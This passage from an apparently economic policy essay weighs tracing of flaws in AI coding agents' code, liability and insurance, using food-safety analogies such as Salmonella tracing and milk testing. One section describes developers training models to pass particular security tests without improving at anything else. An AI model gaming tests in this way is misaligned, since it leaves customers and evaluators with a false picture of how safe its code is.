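Naming the worst chicken plants worked overall, but the fixed threshold had side effects. Bovay found that, under one version of the rules, plants relaxed once their good results guaranteed that they would stay off the list. In 2011, the department lowered the threshold for naming from 7 positive samples to 6. Middling plants tended to improve, but the worst got worse, perhaps because they saw no chance of passing. The overall rate of positive samples more than doubled. If a regulator or a large customer approved every model version with a flaw rate below 5%, developers might similarly stop improving at 4.9%. Publishing each version's flaw rate would give them a reason to keep lowering it.

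A penalty can also fall on suppliers who did nothing wrong. During a Salmonella outbreak in 2010, US producers could trace contaminated eggs to the box, and shops had no contaminated eggs left. Even so, *Safe or Not?* (Toledo and Villas-Boas, 2019) found that egg sales at a national grocery chain's Californian shops fell by 7% to 9% for at least three months. A serious failure traced to one model version might likewise make customers wary of every coding agent. The developer at fault would then share the cost with its careful competitors.

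Good tracing should limit this. *Traceability, recalls, industry reputation and product safety* (Pouliot and Sumner, 2013) describes how better tracing protects an industry's reputation by making recalls smaller. The egg sales suggest that consumers don't always pay attention to such details. Professional buyers of coding agents are more likely to read a recall notice carefully, so the benefit may be larger in software.

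### Cheap faults, costly faults and careless reviewers

Tracing tends to remove the faults that are easiest to fix. A farmer can stop adding water to milk immediately and loses little but the extra volume. Reducing bacteria takes constant care over hygiene, and Xu found that tracing had no lasting effect on bacteria levels. In Uganda, the milk's protein content, which depends on the cows and their feed, also did not change.

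Model developers can reduce some flaws. The best evidence is the drop in insecure code that Santos de Moura and colleagues measured between GPT-4o and GPT-5, although it doesn't show what the improvement cost or whether OpenAI was aiming for it. Some flaws are probably like the added water. If a version keeps leaving out a check that it could easily include, a few more training examples may be enough to fix it. Others are more like the bacteria, because the safe code depends on facts about a project that the model hasn't seen. Penalising a developer for those would raise its prices without making its models much safer.

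A safer model can also make people careless. Suppose a model put a flaw in 4% of its changes and reviewers caught 80% of the flaws, so 0.8% of changes were released with a flaw. A new version halves the rate to 2%. If reviewers trust it more and catch only half of the flaws, 1% of changes are released with a flaw, and customers are worse off than before. In this example, the benefit of the better model disappears once the reviewers' catch rate falls to 60%.

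No study described here measured how carefully reviewers checked code before and after a model became safer. The chicken plants in Bovay's study became less careful when a bad result could no longer hurt them, which suggests that reviewers might do the same if someone else paid for failures. Software teams currently bear most of the cost of failures themselves, so they have a good reason to keep checking. They would have less reason if model developers began compensating them in full.

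### When better tracing is worth money

A model developer's expected cost from a flaw is roughly:

expected cost = failures × harm per failure × chance of tracing × developer's share

Suppose one model version causes 1,000 failures a year, each of which does $10,000 of damage, for a total of $10 million. The developer could halve the number of failures by spending $500,000 on training and testing. This would prevent $5 million of damage, so it is obviously worth doing for society as a whole. Whether it is worth doing for the developer depends on the last two terms of the formula:

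| Chance of tracing | Developer's share | Expected cost | Saving from the fix | Worth $500,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | $150,000 | $75,000 | No |
| 50% | 30% | $1,500,000 | $750,000 | Yes |
| 50% | 1% | $50,000 | $25,000 | No |
| 100% | 1% | $100,000 | $50,000 | No |
| 5% | 100% | $500,000 | $250,000 | No |

The fix pays for the developer only if the chance of tracing multiplied by the developer's share is more than 10%. That threshold is the cost of the fix divided by the damage it prevents. With a 30% share, the developer would have to expect people to trace more than a third of the failures. If a contract sets the share below 10%, even perfect tracing is not enough.

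Better tracing therefore matters most when the developer's share is large and few people can currently trace a failure. This would apply to an injured person suing the developer directly in the EU, because no contract can limit what they recover. For a business that lost only sales, the usual exclusion of lost profits brings the share close to zero, so spending money on tracing would do little to influence the developer through the courts.

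A court could make up for poor tracing by awarding damages greater than the harm. If people trace only one failure in 20, damages of 20 times the harm would give the developer the same expected cost as perfect tracing. But a wrong attribution would also cost 20 times as much, which is hard to justify while the evidence of code authorship is so unreliable.

The formula leaves out lost customers, which may cost a developer more than any lawsuit. If each traced failure led a customer to cancel a $5,000 subscription, tracing half of the 1,000 failures would cost the developer $2.5 million in sales. The fix would prevent half of that loss. A contract can't limit such losses, because the customer is free to leave.

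### How attribution can backfire

Tools that sign their work look worse in public counts such as Georgia Tech's. If those counts start to reduce sales, a vendor can switch off the signature in an afternoon, whereas making the model safer could take months. An incentive meant to improve the code would then mainly lead vendors to remove the evidence of which model wrote it.

The obvious remedy is to require every coding agent to write a trace record automatically, so that no vendor gains by stopping. Such a requirement can take years to come into force. The US government's rule on tracing records for food was due to apply from January 2026, but companies weren't ready, and Congress has since barred the government from enforcing it before 20 July 2028, according to *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule*, by the Congressional Research Service. Recording the model version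 should be easier than tracking lettuce through several warehouses, because the harness already has the version's name. Large customers can also make complete records a condition of buying the tool, without waiting for a law.

Labels alone would still penalise the most popular tools, so the published figures should be failure rates instead of counts. Vendors would therefore have to disclose how much code their tools write, perhaps to an auditor.

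A developer can also train a model to pass particular tests. If developers know that a test covers missing login checks, their models may learn to include those checks without improving at anything else. Bovay cites research on similar behaviour, such as manufacturers making refrigerators that just meet the standard for an energy-efficiency label. Testers can make it harder to train for a test by keeping some tasks secret and replacing them regularly. Failures from real projects are a useful check, because a developer can't predict them as easily as test questions.

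Software teams also have a reason to distort the results. If naming a model lets a team recover money or avoid embarrassment, the team may blame the model for an error caused by an old instruction or a skipped test. It is easy to present the model's authorship of the code as the cause of the failure. The team should therefore have to provide the context and its test results along with the model's name, and the model's developer should be able to respond with a replay.

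Giving tracing information only to companies in the middle of the chain may not help customers. In the economic model of *Traceability in a supply chain with repeated moral hazard*, a company that can trace products to suppliers can threaten the careless ones more credibly, but it can also more easily agree with some suppliers to cut quality. Similarly, a tool vendor with private records might learn that a cheap AI model makes more mistakes and keep using it wherever customers are unlikely to notice. Customers can catch this only if they receive the records too.

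People will also report fewer failures if each report may be used against them. Since the 1970s, US pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. A similar system for AI-written code could keep a team's report out of court. The protection should not cover the underlying logs, or a company could hide damaging evidence by attaching it to a report.

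### Pressure without a lawsuit

Developers can use reports of failures to improve their models even if nobody threatens to sue. The CDC's *PulseNet* page describes how the network traced a Salmonella outbreak in the early 2000s to raw almonds from California. That discovery led to US rules that have required treatment of most Californian almonds sold in North America since 2007. A report that a model version often omits a certain check could be just as useful. The developer could write new training tasks and test the next version on them, and every customer would benefit.

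To do this, the developer needs the request, the relevant files and the corrected code, which many customers will refuse to share. A team could instead send a small invented example that triggers the same mistake. Developers have a commercial reason to collect these examples, since programmers dislike fixing a model's errors. That reason is weaker for security flaws, because they can stay hidden for years after a customer has paid.

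Buyers can put pressure on AI developers by comparing model versions before choosing one. By 2000, about two-thirds of US chicken plants had contracts with buyers whose safety standards were stricter than the government's, according to Ollinger and Bovay. Ollinger and Rhodes (2017), in *Regulation, Market Signals, and the Provision of Food Safety*, conclude that such contracts and other market pressures raise safety above the legal minimum. A large bank could apply similar pressure by testing each new version on its own tasks and refusing to adopt one that wrote less secure code than the last. The test runs might cost a few thousand dollars, a trivial amount for a bank but an inconvenient one for a small company.

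This would usually work better than a lawsuit because nobody would have to prove what caused a particular failure. But if buyers care mostly about speed and price, as Uganda's milk buyers cared mostly about volume, testing will remove the worst models without rewarding the best.

Insurers could give buyers who would otherwise ignore safety a financial reason to care about it. Suppose a software team has a 1% chance each year of a $2 million failure, an expected loss of $20,000 a year. If a safer model version halves that chance, an insurer can afford to cut the team's annual premium by up to $10,000. The team then has an immediate reason to choose the safer version, and the insurer has a reason to ask which version the team uses.

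So far, some insurers have excluded AI instead of pricing the risk. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including the professional cover that a software company would rely on. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, prepared optional generative AI exclusions for use in general liability policies from January 2026. Insurers have little history of AI losses, and they worry that one faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once.

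These exclusions could discourage labelling. Under US law, an insurer that relies on an exclusion normally has to show that it applies, and a commit that lists Claude as co-author would help it do so. A team with such a policy would therefore be more likely to have a claim paid, at least in the short run, if it stopped labelling its commits. An insurer could avoid this by charging a lower premium to teams that keep complete records and refusing cover only when a team has hidden its use of AI.

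Some companies sell insurance against AI errors. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays for losses when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Insurers base the price of such a policy on measured performance, which is what a developer would have to improve. They also need to know when the model or its configuration changed, so they may demand the serving identifiers that customers have not managed to get.

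### Should the software team pay?

The case for leaving liability with the software team is strong. The team decides what to build, knows how much harm a failure would do, and chooses how much to test before release. The model developer usually doesn't know whether the model's code will run a school timetable or an insulin pump. At Moonwell, one simple test would have prevented the loss. If model developers had to pay for every such failure, they would have to charge careful teams for the mistakes of careless ones, and they might forbid the use of their models for medical software.

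A team that has to pay for failures in its software should be willing to pay more for a safer model, and that higher price can give the model developer an incentive to make one. In theory, the developer would then not need to be liable at all. But this works only if teams can tell which versions are safer, so even someone who thinks the team should be liable has good reason to want traceability.

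The invented flaw from before shows when the developer should act as well. Suppose the 1,000 failures are spread over 5,000 software teams, and each team could add a test for $400 a year that catches 90% of its failures. If every team added the test, the tests would cost $2 million and prevent $9 million of damage. The developer's $500,000 fix would then prevent only 50 of the remaining 100 failures and just pay for itself. If only half of the teams added the test, 550 failures would remain, and the same fix would prevent $2.75 million of damage. The developer's fix is valuable because many teams won't test properly, and it protects all of their customers at once.

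Small teams are a further problem for the rival view. A three-person company that causes $5 million of damage will go bankrupt long before it has paid, whereas the model developer can usually pay. The threat of liability therefore gives the small company too little reason to be careful, and its bankruptcy leaves victims without compensation.

The software team should probably remain liable to the people it harms, but be able to recover part of the money from the model developer in certain cases. The clearest cases are a fault in the developer's servers, a dangerous weakness the developer knew about and didn't disclose, and a flaw rate well above that of comparable models. In the last case, the developer's share could equal the excess fraction. If a version omits a check 4% of the time and its competitors omit it 1% of the time, the developer would pay for three-quarters of the harm and the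 team for the rest. The team would still have a reason to test, and the developer would have a reason to fix the flaw. Contracts between large companies could set a different share, but a clause capping the developer's liability at one year's fees should not apply to a danger the developer had concealed.

This rule would not penalize developers for mistakes that every model makes, because no developer's rate would stand out. A minimum security standard or a demand from large buyers would give developers a stronger incentive to fix those mistakes than tracing individual failures would.
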